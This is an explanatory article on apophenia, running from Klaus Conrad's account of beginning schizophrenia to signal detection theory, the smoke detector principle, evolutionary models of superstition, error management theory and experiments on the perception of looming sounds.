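# Apophenia and false causal inference: why seeing patterns that are not there can be adaptive, and how it relates to psychosis

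## What apophenia is and where the idea comes from

Apophenia is the tendency to perceive meaningful patterns or connections where none exist. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word in 1958 to describe an experience he had observed in people developing schizophrenia. Psychologists now also use it for a habit that almost everyone has.

Roulette offers a simple example of apophenia. No spin of the wheel affects the next, yet the compulsive gamblers whom the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar described in 1988 kept finding links between spins. According to Kiran and Chaudhury's summary in *Understanding delusions* (2009), players tended to leave their chips on a number that had just won, because they thought it was lucky, and after a loss they moved to numbers that had not yet come up. If they had bet on a number next to the winner, or arithmetically related to it, they took this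 as a sign that their luck was returning. Nearly every number on the wheel is related to the winner in one of those ways, so a player could almost always find a sign.

*Do delusions have and give meaning?* (Ritunnano and Bortolotti, 2021) gives a clinical example, quoting a person who began to hear many low voices at once, like a radio between stations, while driving home from work. They came to think that everyone at work was judging them, could read their thoughts and could hear them speak even when their mouth was closed. Part of this might have been true, since colleagues do judge each other's work, but Ritunnano and Bortolotti still count it as a delusion because the person did not have enough evidence for it.

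Pareidolia and causal illusions are both kinds of apophenia. Pareidolia is the perception of a face, an object or a voice in noise, such as a grin in the front of a car, and people who see the grin usually know it isn't real. A causal illusion is a judgement that one event causes another when the contingency between them is zero. Contingency, written ΔP, is the probability of the effect when the candidate cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. If someone's headaches clear within an hour on 70% of the days when they take a herbal remedy and on 70% of the days when they don't, ΔP is zero, and the belief that the remedy works is a causal illusion. Superstitious behaviour is acting as if one event caused or predicted another when it does not, whatever the actor believes. It may or may not come from apophenia, since a player can blow on the dice without expecting anything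 from it.

A hallucination is a perception, such as a voice, with no outside source. A delusion is a firmly held belief that resists strong contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not share. Psychosis is a state in which someone has delusions, hallucinations or both. Schizophrenia is an often lasting disorder that combines psychosis with disordered thinking and, frequently, a loss of motivation and feeling. Psychosis also occurs in bipolar disorder, severe depression and other conditions. Schizotypy is a set of personality traits in the general population that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. The unusual perceptions and beliefs among these traits are called positive schizotypy.

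Psychiatrists disagree about where these boundaries lie. Karl Jaspers, whose *General Psychopathology* (1913) shaped the field, held that a delusion need not be false. His example, which Kiran and Chaudhury repeat, is a pathologically jealous husband whose wife really is having an affair. The husband's belief is true, but he holds it for the wrong reasons and is still deluded. In *Making sense of “senseless actions” in relation to criminal insanity*, Heilskov, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026) define psychosis as a fundamentally impaired sense of reality. They object that textbooks and manuals often reduce it to a list of symptoms. The objection is relevant to Conrad, who thought the structure of a patient's experience changed well before the patient could state any delusion.

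### Conrad's study of soldiers

Conrad (1905–1961), who had joined the Nazi Party in 1940, gathered his material in 1941 and 1942 from 107 men admitted to a military hospital with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. He did not publish it until 1958, in *Die beginnende Schizophrenie* ("Beginning schizophrenia"). According to Marina González (2023), in *Las fases iniciales de la psicosis*, he analysed one patient, Rainer, most closely and used the other cases to add detail and supply statistics. Only fragments of the book have appeared in English, which may be why the word "apophenia" is so much better known than the study.

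The method came from Gestalt psychology, which held that people experience structured wholes standing out against a background, rather than sums of separate sensations. Conrad thought that psychiatrists had limited themselves to tracing a symptom to the brain or interpreting it through the patient's life story. He wanted first to describe how the experience itself was structured. In a 1952 essay, included in English in Sass's *Anthology of German Psychiatric Texts* (2007), he tried this with the example of a man trying to remember the name of a character in Thomas Mann's *Buddenbrooks*. At first the man has only a feeling that the name is Italian. Then he thinks of wrong names with the right initial. When his wife finds "Permaneder", the tension disappears at once. Conrad compared the arrival of a lost name to a revelation, and his account of psychosis describes a similar sequence of mounting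 tension and sudden disclosure.

Conrad called the first phase trema, theatre slang for an actor's nerves before going on stage. He observed that patients feel under pressure and sense that something is about to change their lives, for better or worse. His patients had trouble describing the state. Some spoke of tension or dread, and a few of cheerful excitement. Others felt guilty, as though awaiting punishment for a crime they could not name, or despaired to the point of suicide. One soldier, Conrad's Case 91, had been anxious since June 1940 in a way he had never known before, and expected to be punished without knowing what for. By January 1941 he was convinced that something was against him and that nobody would tell him what it was. He then stabbed himself with a pocketknife. Conrad interpreted such "senseless actions" as attempts to break an unbearable tension.

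Distrust often grows during trema. Conrad compared this distrust to the fear of someone walking through a dark wood, who is frightened less by the tree or the owl than by everything unseen behind them. Other people's words likewise matter less to the patient than what those people leave unsaid and what they might be doing out of sight. The background, which healthy people can ignore, is no longer neutral. Conrad found some form of this "delusional mood" in nearly every case. The patient is sure that something is going on and begs to be told what it is. Conrad compared the patient's position to that of a person from whom everyone else is hiding bad news.

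Conrad called the second phase apophany, from a Greek verb for showing or making appear. He described the experience as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" together with a specific feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. Patients can find this new significance in anything, including a thing seen, a memory or a passing thought. According to Marina González, Conrad chose the word because patients in this state insist that they know exactly how things are and need no proof, and so behave as people do when faced with a revelation.

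Conrad's explanation was that the patient can no longer change reference point, or see the situation through other people's eyes. A suspicious person who can still do this, even briefly, is not ill in his sense. He compared two men. One wakes in total darkness, notices that everybody around him is going about in daylight, and works out that he has gone blind. The other wakes in a world that seems to threaten his existence. He would need to make the same comparison with other people to discover that the change is in himself, but the change has left him unable to make it. Conrad considered this inability the essence of delusion, which would explain why contrary evidence fails to dislodge one.

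Apophany can also bring relief. Jaspers had already written that a delusion may free a patient from an enormous burden. In a study by the psychiatrist Glenn Roberts, cited by Ritunnano and Bortolotti, patients with elaborate delusions scored higher on two questionnaires about purpose in life than patients in remission, rehabilitation nurses and trainee Anglican priests. The comparison cannot establish that the delusions produced the sense of purpose, and Ritunnano and Bortolotti stress that any benefit is often temporary and comes with serious harm.

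Conrad used the word anastrophe, Greek for "turning back", for a reversal that accompanies apophany, in which the world seems to revolve around the patient. He feels that strangers are watching him, following him and talking about him. Summaries of Conrad disagree on where to place anastrophe. Kiran and Chaudhury list it as a third stage, Sass describes the sense of being at the centre of world events as part of the apophanic phase, and Marina González goes straight from apophany to the next stage, apocalypse. In apocalypse, the patient loses even the altered continuity of meaning that apophany had preserved, and disconnected images flood in. Most patients eventually improve without treatment. In this phase, which Conrad named consolidation, apophany fades from some areas of life and persists in others. Conrad called the lasting change of personality that remains the residue, a term he deliberately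 chose as more neutral than "schizophrenic defect", which psychiatrists of the time used.

According to *Delusion progression process from the perspective of patients with psychoses*, the psychiatrists Huber and Gross later placed delusional mood in Conrad's first stage and delusional perception in the stages after it. In delusional perception, a patient gives a real perception an abnormal meaning. Starting from delusional mood, Shitij Kapur later proposed that psychosis involves aberrant salience, a sense of importance wrongly attached to neutral events.

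### A test on 267 first admissions

Conrad studied a narrow group of patients, all of them male soldiers who already had the diagnosis. He noticed that hardly any of their psychoses had begun with a personal conflict, and he attributed this to the uniformity of military life.

Hambrecht and Häfner (1993), in *Trema, Apophänie, Apokalypse*, tested Conrad's phases on a much better sample, 267 people whom the ABC Schizophrenia Study in Mannheim had selected to represent first admissions. They reconstructed how each patient's symptoms had emerged and sorted them into the phases. Trema was often the first stage, but the results did not confirm that apophany came next, followed by apocalypse. Hambrecht and Häfner concluded that the model does not generalise completely.

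They also warned about their method and planned to check the results against reports from people close to the patients. Patients may misremember the order of events at the onset of their illness. Conrad's descriptions of how a person's whole world changes are also hard to convert into a checklist of symptoms, which may explain part of the failure. Marina González, who admires Conrad, insists that his stages are structures of experience, not phases. On that reading, finding them out of order would be weaker evidence against his theory, but there would also be less of the theory to test.

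The result for trema is also weaker than it sounds. Anxiety, tension and low mood are common, and most people who have them never become psychotic. A study that starts from patients with schizophrenia cannot show how often trema occurs without psychosis following. *Identification of trema in first episode psychosis* (Alvarez Garcia, García Martínez and Nocete Navarro, 2022) describes a man of 29 who came to an emergency department after a month of severe anxiety that had begun when he lost his job. His language had changed and he had episodes of feeling detached from himself, and doctors diagnosed a psychotic episode. The anxiety and job loss alone would not have distinguished him from many other patients there.

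### From revelation to ordinary error

Conrad's *Apophänie* became "apophenia" in English, and its meaning loosened. The Swiss neuropsychologist Peter Brugger helped to extend its use beyond psychiatry with "From Haunted Brain to Haunted Science", a 2001 chapter on paranormal and pseudoscientific thought that treated the readiness to connect unrelated things as common to psychosis and creativity. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, then replaced the psychiatric word with "patternicity", which he coined in a 2008 *Scientific American* article of that name for "the tendency to find meaningful patterns in meaningless noise". He classed it as a type I error, or false positive, and argued that evolution would favour it wherever such errors did less harm than missing a real pattern.

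Shermer's examples range from the face that some people see on Mars to the belief that the Bush administration organised the attacks of 11 September 2001. People can see the face at a glance without believing anything further, whereas those who hold the conspiracy theory use a good deal of reasoning to support it and defend it. Using one label for both is convenient, but it doesn't establish whether they have a common cause.

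Conrad's idea had two other features that Shermer's lacks. In apophany, the patient feels that what he notices is about him, as when he believes that strangers are watching him. It also comes as a revelation, and he is certain of it without having reasoned his way there. A statistical false positive has neither feature. In the early 2000s, women working at a broadcaster's studios in Queensland had breast cancer at six times the rate in the rest of the state, and an investigation found no link to anything about the site. Someone who still blamed the building might well be making a causal error, but they would not need to feel that the cluster was a message to them, and they could change their mind after reading the report.

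Whether this loss matters depends on what delusions are. Ritunnano and Bortolotti hold that delusions are irrational in the same way as prejudices and superstitions, since people hold all three firmly, on poor evidence and despite counterevidence. If so, it makes sense to study ordinary false positives for clues to psychosis. Jaspers, by contrast, held that in what he called primary delusions the patient experiences the meaning directly, much as other people experience a colour, with no understandable step leading up to it. An experiment that counts how often people report a pattern in noise might then miss what Conrad was describing. The two views are not entirely incompatible, because a feeling of significance could arise without any inference and still make a person more likely to report a pattern. A study would have to measure both the feeling and the reports to test this.

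### Four outcomes, and the odds beforehand

Studies of false patterns mostly use the terms of signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. An observer has to say whether a signal is present. If it is, saying yes is a hit and saying no is a miss. If it isn't, saying yes is a false alarm and saying no is a correct rejection.

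An observer can make frequent false alarms because of low sensitivity or a low criterion. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells signal from noise, regardless of how readily they say yes. The criterion is how much evidence they require before saying yes. The three invented observers below each judge 100 images that contain a hidden figure and 100 that do not.

| Observer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
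|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69 | 1.0 | 0 |

These figures come from converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, written z. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The criterion is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a negative value means a readiness to say yes. B and C both see 31 figures that are not there, so a researcher who reported only false alarms could not tell them apart. B can tell signal from noise as well as A can but says yes on less evidence, and so gets more hits as well as more false alarms. C is worse at telling signal from noise and has the extra false alarms without getting more hits.

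The remaining tool is Bayes' rule, which gives how far an observer should change a belief when evidence arrives. The odds that a hypothesis is true, given the evidence, equal the odds beforehand (the prior) multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that only one image in 100 contains a figure, and that A judges 10,000 images with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before. A will find 84 of the 100 real figures but will also report 1,584 that do not exist, so only about 5% of A's sightings will be correct. When half the images contained figures, 84% were correct, even though A's eyesight and standards were the same.

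On the same 10,000 images, B would be right in about 3% of its sightings but would miss only 7 real figures, compared with 16 for A. Which does better depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

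## When acting on a doubtful causal link pays

Among the 10,000 images, observer B found 9 more real figures than observer A and reported 1,485 more that did not exist. If correct answers do no harm, B does better than A only when a miss is more than 165 times as harmful as a false alarm (1,485 ÷ 9). Hardly anyone would consider missing a hidden figure that harmful. The difference in harm is greater for an animal listening for predators, which runs a short distance after a false alarm but may die after a miss.

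Suppose the animal hears grass rustle. Sometimes a predator is moving through the grass, and sometimes it is only the wind. Let p be the probability that a rustle is followed by an attack, b the harm that running away would prevent if there is one, and c the cost of running, in energy and lost feeding time. (Signal detection theorists also write c for the criterion, but here it always means a cost.) An animal that ignores the rustle loses b in a fraction p of cases, or pb on average. An animal that runs loses c every time, predator or no predator. Running is therefore the better policy when

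pb > c, or equivalently p > c/b.

If an animal loses 1 unit by running and 50 units by staying when the threat is real, running is the better choice whenever p, the chance that a rustle signals a real threat, is above 2%. With p at 5%, an animal that runs from 100 rustles loses 100 units and is wrong 95 times on average. Staying put would lose it 5 × 50 = 250 units, so running leaves it 150 units better off.

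b and c must be in the same unit, and biologists use fitness, roughly an individual's contribution of offspring to later generations. b includes only the harm that the response prevents, so if running saves the animal half the time, b is half as large and p has to be twice as high.

The rule depends on the probability of danger after the event, not on the contingency. Suppose attacks follow 5% of rustles but are just as likely in any silent moment. The contingency is then zero, yet pb still exceeds c. The animal should run even when it hears no rustle, so it gains nothing by listening for one. Treating the rustle as a signal helps only if the probability of attack is above c/b after a rustle and below c/b without one, so there must be a real contingency, although it can be very small.

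### From a probability to a criterion

An animal hears a noise of a certain loudness, and nothing tells it what p is. Signal detection theory gives the loudness at which it should start to run. The noise enters Bayes' rule as a likelihood ratio, here how many times more likely a noise that loud is with a predator present than without one. Since p > c/b means the same as odds above c/(b − c), the animal should run when

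likelihood ratio > (odds against danger beforehand) × c/(b − c).

The best criterion is the loudness at which the two sides are equal. The term b − c is the animal's net gain from running when there is a predator, since it loses c by running either way. If danger and safety are equally likely beforehand and b is ten times c, the animal should run whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1/9, which includes some noises that are several times more typical of wind than of a predator. If predators are rarer, the criterion rises and the animal should ignore more faint noises.

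### The smoke detector principle

The American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse used this reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as vomiting, coughing and panic, so often occur when there is no threat. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), he supposed that fleeing in panic uses 300 kilocalories and that an unprotected attack does damage equivalent to 300,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand, and at that threshold 999 flights out of 1,000 are false alarms. He called this the smoke detector principle, since people accept alarms for burnt toast so that they will also be warned of a fire. Johnson and colleagues (2013) point out that smoke alarms are deliberately set this way. A detector can't always distinguish particles from toast from those of a burning house, so an alarm that never reacted to toast would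 miss some fires.

The figure of 999 in 1,000 applies only to flights from the faintest noise worth fleeing from. The animal also flees from louder noises, which come from predators more often, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all its flights. To calculate the share of false alarms among all responses, Nesse assumed that the strengths of dangerous and harmless cues each follow a normal distribution, with means two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2, the sensitivity of observers A and B).

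| Cues that signal danger | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of responding | False alarms at the threshold | False alarms among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 89% |

Nesse gives 37% for the first case because he used a likelihood ratio of 1/11, but his inequality implies 1/9. This does not affect the other results.

In the second case the animal flees from 99.3% of harmless cues, but only half its flights are false alarms because only half the cues are harmless. If an animal fled from everything, its share of false alarms would equal the share of cues that are harmless, and using the evidence at all would lower it. Very high shares of false alarms therefore require danger to be rare as well as serious. Sharper senses also lower the share. If the averages in the third case were four standard deviations apart, false alarms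 would fall from 89% to 65% of all responses.

Nesse has not always distinguished the chance of danger that justifies fleeing from the share of alarms that turn out to be real. In a short summary, *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he supposes that an animal loses 10,000 calories if a lion attacks and uses 100 if it flees, and correctly finds that fleeing is worthwhile when the chance of a lion is above 1%. He then concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, which would be true only if every noise the animal fled from carried exactly a 1% chance of a lion.

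It is unknown how closely real defences match these figures. Nesse looked for measurements of how strongly dangerous and harmless cues overlap for any biological defence and found none. His indirect evidence is that doctors routinely suppress pain, fever and coughs, usually without harm, as one would expect if many of these responses are unnecessary. But the body has overlapping defences, so a patient might do well even when the suppressed response was needed. Suppression sometimes does harm, as when codeine suppresses a cough and pneumonia follows.

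Even a well-set threshold can drift. Nesse notes that each narrow escape from a predator is evidence that the area is dangerous, so it makes sense for the threshold to fall afterwards. But people react to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger, so a false alarm can also lower the threshold and make the next one more likely. He suggests that panic disorder may be a runaway process of this kind. If he is right, a mechanism that helped most people could still give some of them useless alarms.

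### Foster and Kokko's model of superstition

Foster and Kokko (2009), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, applied the inequality to superstition, which evolutionary biologists had largely left to psychologists. They asked when natural selection would favour treating one event as the cause of another. In their simplest version, as with the rustling grass, selection favours responding when pb > c, with b and c measured in fitness. The animal only has to behave as though the first event led to the second, and it needs no concept of a cause to do so.

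Foster and Kokko described their inequality as a cross between Hamilton's rule and Pascal's wager. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping a relative when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The two rules have the same form because both scale down an uncertain benefit. In Hamilton's rule, r reflects the chance that the relative carries the same gene, while p in Foster and Kokko's rule is the chance that the danger is real.

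The comparison with Pascal, which Nesse also makes, concerns the size of b. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should live as a believer even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. If b is infinite, pb exceeds any finite stake for every p above zero. In biology, however, b is finite, because an animal cannot lose more than all its future reproduction. If a response reduces an animal's future reproduction by a thousandth, responding to a danger with a probability of one in a million is a mistake.

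This limit affects the values of p at which errors should be most common. An animal that follows the rule ignores events with p below c/b, so it makes no false alarms there. Above c/b it responds every time and is wrong in a fraction 1 − p of cases, which shrinks as p rises. The ratio c/b varies between events. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The animal will then respond to a fraction p of the events whose probability of danger is p, and false alarms will make up p(1 − p) of those events. That is about 1% when p is 0.01, 25% when p is 0.5, and 1% again when p is 0.99. If c is usually small compared with b, the peak moves towards lower values of p. Foster and Kokko expected errors to be most common when the probability of a real association is low to moderate, because animals should seldom act on extremely weak links and will seldom be wrong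 about very strong ones.

The simple model can explain frequent errors about links that are sometimes real, but not a response to something that never predicts danger. When p is zero, pb is also zero, so any loss from responding outweighs it. Superstitions often seem to be responses of this kind, so Foster and Kokko added another event to the model.

### Rustling grass and rustling trees

In the extended model, the animal hears rustles in both the grass and the trees. A predator follows a rustle in the grass with probability p but never follows one in the trees. Suppose that b = 1, c = 0.1, both sounds are equally frequent, and the animal mistakes each for the other 30% of the time.

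An animal that runs only from what it hears as grass will run from 70% of real grass sounds and 30% of real tree sounds. Over one rustle of each kind, it runs once on average (0.7 + 0.3) and loses 0.1 by running. It gains 0.7p by escaping 70% of the predators. Its net gain compared with never running is 0.7p − 0.1, which is positive when p is above 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.14.

An animal that runs from both sounds loses 0.2 by running twice and gains p by escaping every predator, so its net gain is p − 0.2. This is larger than 0.7p − 0.1 when 0.3p > 0.1, which means p is above about 0.33.

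| Probability p after grass | Never run | Run from grass only | Run from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0** | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0 | **0.075** | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | **0.30** |

When p is 0.5, the best policy is for the animal to run every time it hears a rustle in the trees, even though no tree rustle has ever signaled a predator. Three quarters of its runs are false alarms. Running is still the best policy because the animal mishears 30% of grass sounds as tree sounds, and half of those misheard sounds signal a predator.

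The result depends on how often the animal confuses the sounds. With no confusion, running from grass is worthwhile when p is above 0.1, as in the simple model, and running from trees is never worthwhile because it catches no extra predators. Running from trees as well becomes worthwhile when p exceeds c/b divided by the rate of confusion. At 10% confusion this threshold is 1, so at lower rates running from trees is never worthwhile. When confusion is total, the animal is guessing, with a 50% error rate, and the thresholds for grass and trees are both 0.2. The animal should then run from both sounds if p is above 0.2 and from neither if p is below it, so running from grass alone is never the best strategy.

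When the animal hears a sound as trees, the chance of a predator is 0.3p, so running when 0.3pb > c follows the original rule. Someone watching which plant moved would call the flight from trees superstitious. The model therefore explains some apparent superstition as a result of low sensitivity, and better hearing would remove it. It doesn't show that an animal benefits from responding to an event it can tell is irrelevant.

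People can tell apart the events that superstitions link, so confusion between sounds is a poor explanation of human superstitions. But Foster and Kokko's argument also applies when people don't know which events are causally linked. Someone who falls ill after a dinner of six dishes may not know which one was responsible. If finding out would mean getting ill again, avoiding all six may be sensible, even though five are harmless. This kind of uncertainty is much more common in human life than confusion between sounds, but that doesn't show that any particular superstition came from it.

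In *Evolution of the obvious*, a blog post on Foster and Kokko's model, Menon objects that one false association may do little harm but a hundred may do a lot, and that the model doesn't account for their number. Part of this objection fails. If each response passes the test pb > c and the costs and benefits simply add up, a hundred such responses are worthwhile together. A rule against opening umbrellas indoors would fail the test on its own, however many similar rules a person followed. But costs and benefits often don't simply add up. An animal that has fled fifty times today may starve if it flees again, and two responses that protect against the same predator share a single benefit.

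Nesse gives an example of a small cost that accumulates. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although he puts the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day at less than 1 in 100,000. He suggests that towns might be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

### Error management theory

Martie Haselton and David Buss gave the argument its best-known psychological form. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that if false alarms and misses had unequal costs over evolutionary history, natural selection would have produced minds that reliably lean towards the cheaper error. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, later derived the theory from signal detection theory and used it to explain a long list of biases. In their version each of the four outcomes has its own effect on fitness,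 and a person should adopt a belief when

likelihood ratio > (odds against it beforehand) × (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit − value of a miss).

The rule for the rustling grass is a special case in which a correct rejection is worth 0, a false alarm and a hit are each worth −c, and a miss is worth −b. The last fraction then becomes c/(b − c). Haselton and Nettle use "belief" broadly, to mean behaving or reasoning as if something were true. Whether selection should distort beliefs as well as actions is a separate question.

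Their main example is an object in the grass that could be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common, and moving away from a stick is a loss of 1 unit. If ignoring a snake is also a loss of 1 unit, moving is worthwhile only if the likelihood ratio is above 9. If ignoring a snake is a loss of 50, the required ratio falls to 9 × 1/50 = 0.18, so a person should move even if what they see is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. Because sticks are also nine times as common, an object at that threshold is about fifty times as likely to be a stick as a snake.

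Haselton and Nettle count any required ratio other than 1 as a bias, including the ratio of 9. But a person who only wanted to be right as often as possible would also use 9 here, because snakes are rare. Their definition therefore includes some biases that come from sensible use of the prior, not from how harmful each error is. An experimenter who wants to show error management has to separate these two sources of bias.

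The theory can also predict too much doubt. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man will stay to help raise a child, and assume that 60% of men would. If wrongly trusting him does her 30 units of harm and wrongly doubting him does 5, she should believe he will stay only if the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a man who would stay as from one who would not. Haselton and Buss tested this idea in studies of 217 and 289 people and found that women underestimated men's commitment.

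Of the evidence that Haselton and Nettle collected, food aversions come closest to the problem of a doubtful causal link. Getting sick once after eating a food can create a lasting aversion to it, even when the sickness comes long after the meal. The food was often harmless, but avoiding it means losing only one source of calories, while eating a poison can be fatal. Vampire bats do not form such aversions, which would do little to protect them because they live on the blood of living animals. In experiments, people also overestimate how often electric shocks accompany pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets, which are a more plausible source of shocks.

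These findings fit the theory, but nobody has measured how much the errors harmed our ancestors. Haselton and Nettle mostly label the harm "low" or "high" by plausibility, which makes it possible to choose labels that fit an already known bias. For example, people tend to underestimate their risk of health problems. Haselton and Nettle acknowledge that this looks like the opposite of what the theory predicts, and reinterpret it as optimism about one's own efforts to stay healthy. They may be right, but if the theory can accommodate both exaggerating and underestimating danger, neither is strong evidence for it without independent estimates of the harm.

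A cautious choice need not come from an evolved bias, either. In a behavioural experiment, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found that people responded to the incentives in front of them by making more of the errors with smaller penalties and fewer of those with larger penalties. This is good evidence that people can follow something like the pb > c rule, but seeing them do so does not by itself show a bias left over from ancestral conditions.

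The theory's original example faces a similar difficulty. Haselton and Buss argued that men evolved to overestimate women's sexual interest because missing a chance to mate could greatly reduce their reproductive success. *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, a study of speed daters by Lee, Sidari and colleagues, found the usual difference between men and women. But the difference almost vanished once the researchers accounted for the daters' attitudes to casual sex and their tendency to project their own level of interest onto the other person. Projection could be how an evolved bias works, but it could also produce the pattern without one.

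### Do people hear approaching objects as too close?

The perception of approaching sounds is a better test, because the experimenter knows where the sound really is. Preparing too early for an approaching object does little harm compared with the collision that can result from preparing too late, so error management theory predicts that people will err on the early side. Psychologists call the tendency to treat approaching sounds differently from receding ones the auditory looming bias. In a series of experiments, listeners who had to say when an approaching sound would reach them thought it had arrived while it was still some distance away.

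Neuhoff (2016), in *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, tested whether the bias extends to speed. Over the internet, he played 80 people simulated sounds moving at between 34 and 56 miles per hour along a line that passed two metres from the listener. The 77 people whose responses he analysed judged approaching sounds to be moving at 39 miles per hour on average and equivalent receding sounds at 32. The gap was wider for nearby sounds (46 against 35) than for distant ones (32 against 29). In case people had guessed the purpose of the study, he repeated it with 200 others who each heard sounds moving in only one direction, and again found a difference.

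The real average speed was about 45 miles per hour, so listeners underestimated the speed of approaching sounds overall, though by less than they underestimated the speed of receding sounds. Neuhoff reasonably set absolute accuracy aside because people are generally poor at putting numbers on speeds. But a difference between approaching and receding sounds does not by itself establish a margin of safety, since it would also appear if people heard approaching sounds accurately and receding sounds inaccurately.

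According to Neuhoff, earlier studies found that women hear approaching sounds as closer than men do, but found no such difference for receding sounds. They also found that the looming bias is larger in people with less physical strength and poorer cardiac fitness. The theory would predict this if weaker people need more time to get out of the way. Rhesus monkeys also respond differently to approaching and receding sounds.

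Part of the difference in how people respond to approaching and receding sounds seems to exist at birth. In *Cortical signatures of auditory looming bias show cue-specific adaptation*, Ignatiadis, Baier and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain activity of 71 sleeping newborns, up to four days old, and 28 adults. The newborns' auditory cortex responded more strongly to sounds that approached by getting louder than to sounds that receded by getting quieter. It showed no such difference when the only cue was how the outer ear filters sound, which a fetus has no chance to learn. The adults' auditory cortex responded more strongly to approaching sounds with both cues. The newborns did have some experience of changes in loudness, because these reach the womb. Their stronger response to approaching sounds also does not mean that they hear these sounds as closer than they are.

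*Threat-related corticocortical connectivity elicited by rapid auditory looms* (2025) reports that approaching sounds engage frontal brain regions usually associated with threat and fear, even when listeners only have to judge direction. This supports the idea of a warning system, but indirectly, because frontal regions take part in many other tasks and a warning system could also work by increasing attention to a threat without exaggerating it.

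In the most direct challenge, *No error on the side of safety* (February 2026), Merz, Förster and colleagues played students a tone that rose or fell by 15 decibels, then, after a quarter-second pause, a steady tone. The students had to say whether the steady tone was as loud as the end of the changing one. If people exaggerate a sound's approach, they should remember a rising tone as having ended louder than it did. The 30 students in the first experiment did not do this in any condition, and for the louder set of rising tones they erred strongly in the opposite direction.

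People also tend to judge loud sounds as quieter than they are, whether or not the sounds are changing. To correct for this, Merz and colleagues added tones of constant loudness to a second experiment, with 32 students, and subtracted the errors the students made on them. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean that listeners exaggerated the change, rising tones then scored 0.01 and falling tones −0.41. The students judged the end of rising tones almost exactly right but remembered falling tones as ending louder than they did. The usual difference between approaching and retreating sounds therefore came almost entirely from errors about the retreating ones.

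Merz and colleagues argue that people expect sounds to change at a certain speed, and that this expectation distorts what they hear. They suggest that approaching sounds are special because listeners rely more on the actual sound and less on this expectation, and so hear them more accurately. They have not yet tested whether listeners do this.

An evolutionary explanation could still hold in a different form despite this result. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) derives a mathematical model in which the best bias depends on the difference between the losses from the two errors, while the best amount of effort to put into telling signal from noise depends on their sum. Where mistakes cause large losses, selection should therefore improve sensitivity as well as shift the criterion. Neuhoff's listeners could tell the three speeds apart for approaching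 sounds but not for receding ones, which looks like better sensitivity.

However, the new experiments measured remembered loudness, and a person could remember a loudness correctly and still expect the object to arrive sooner than it will. The earlier findings on arrival time remain the best evidence for a margin of safety. Some of the earlier work on distance is less secure. In one of Neuhoff's experiments, listeners judged both approaching and receding sounds to be about 5 metres away when they were 20 metres away. Merz and colleagues point out that the experiment had no stationary sounds for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error was due to motion.

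## Why learners keep false causal beliefs

In Foster and Kokko's model, an animal faces a fixed probability of danger and does not learn from what happens next. People do learn, and someone who wonders whether a ritual works could find out by skipping it. But if the ritual does work, skipping it does harm, so the test may not be worth the risk even for someone who thinks the ritual is probably useless.

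### The price of a test

Suppose a fisher drops a coin into the harbour before every trip and has never lost a net. Suppose also that either the coin prevents a loss that would otherwise happen on every trip, or nothing threatens the nets at all. The fisher would come home with the net in both cases, so years of trips with the coin provide no evidence about which is true. The fisher could find out only by making a trip without the coin.

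Let p be the fisher's estimate of the probability that the ritual works, b the value of the net and c the value of the coin. If p is 10%, b is 50 and c is 1, dropping the coin passes Foster and Kokko's test, since pb is 5 and c is only 1. One trip without the coin loses 5 units on average and saves 1, so the test has a net cost of 4. In return, the fisher has a 90% chance of discovering that the coin is useless and saving 1 unit on every later trip. With n trips still to come after the test, testing pays when

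pb − c < (1 − p)cn.

With these numbers 4 must be less than 0.9n, so the fisher should test the ritual if at least five trips remain.

| Value of the coin | Value of the net | Later trips needed for a test to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 | 500 | 55 |

Suppose a fisher with 20 trips left is 90% sure that dropping a coin does nothing. The fisher should test the ritual if the coin is worth 1 unit, but keep dropping the coin if it is worth 0.1, because stopping would then save too little to justify the risk. If the coin were worth more than 5 units, pb would be less than c, so the fisher would stop dropping it and learn whether it works at no expected loss. A test is also harder to justify when the fisher has more confidence in the ritual. A fisher who thought the coin had a 50% chance of working would need 49 later trips to justify the test shown in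 the second row, rather than five.

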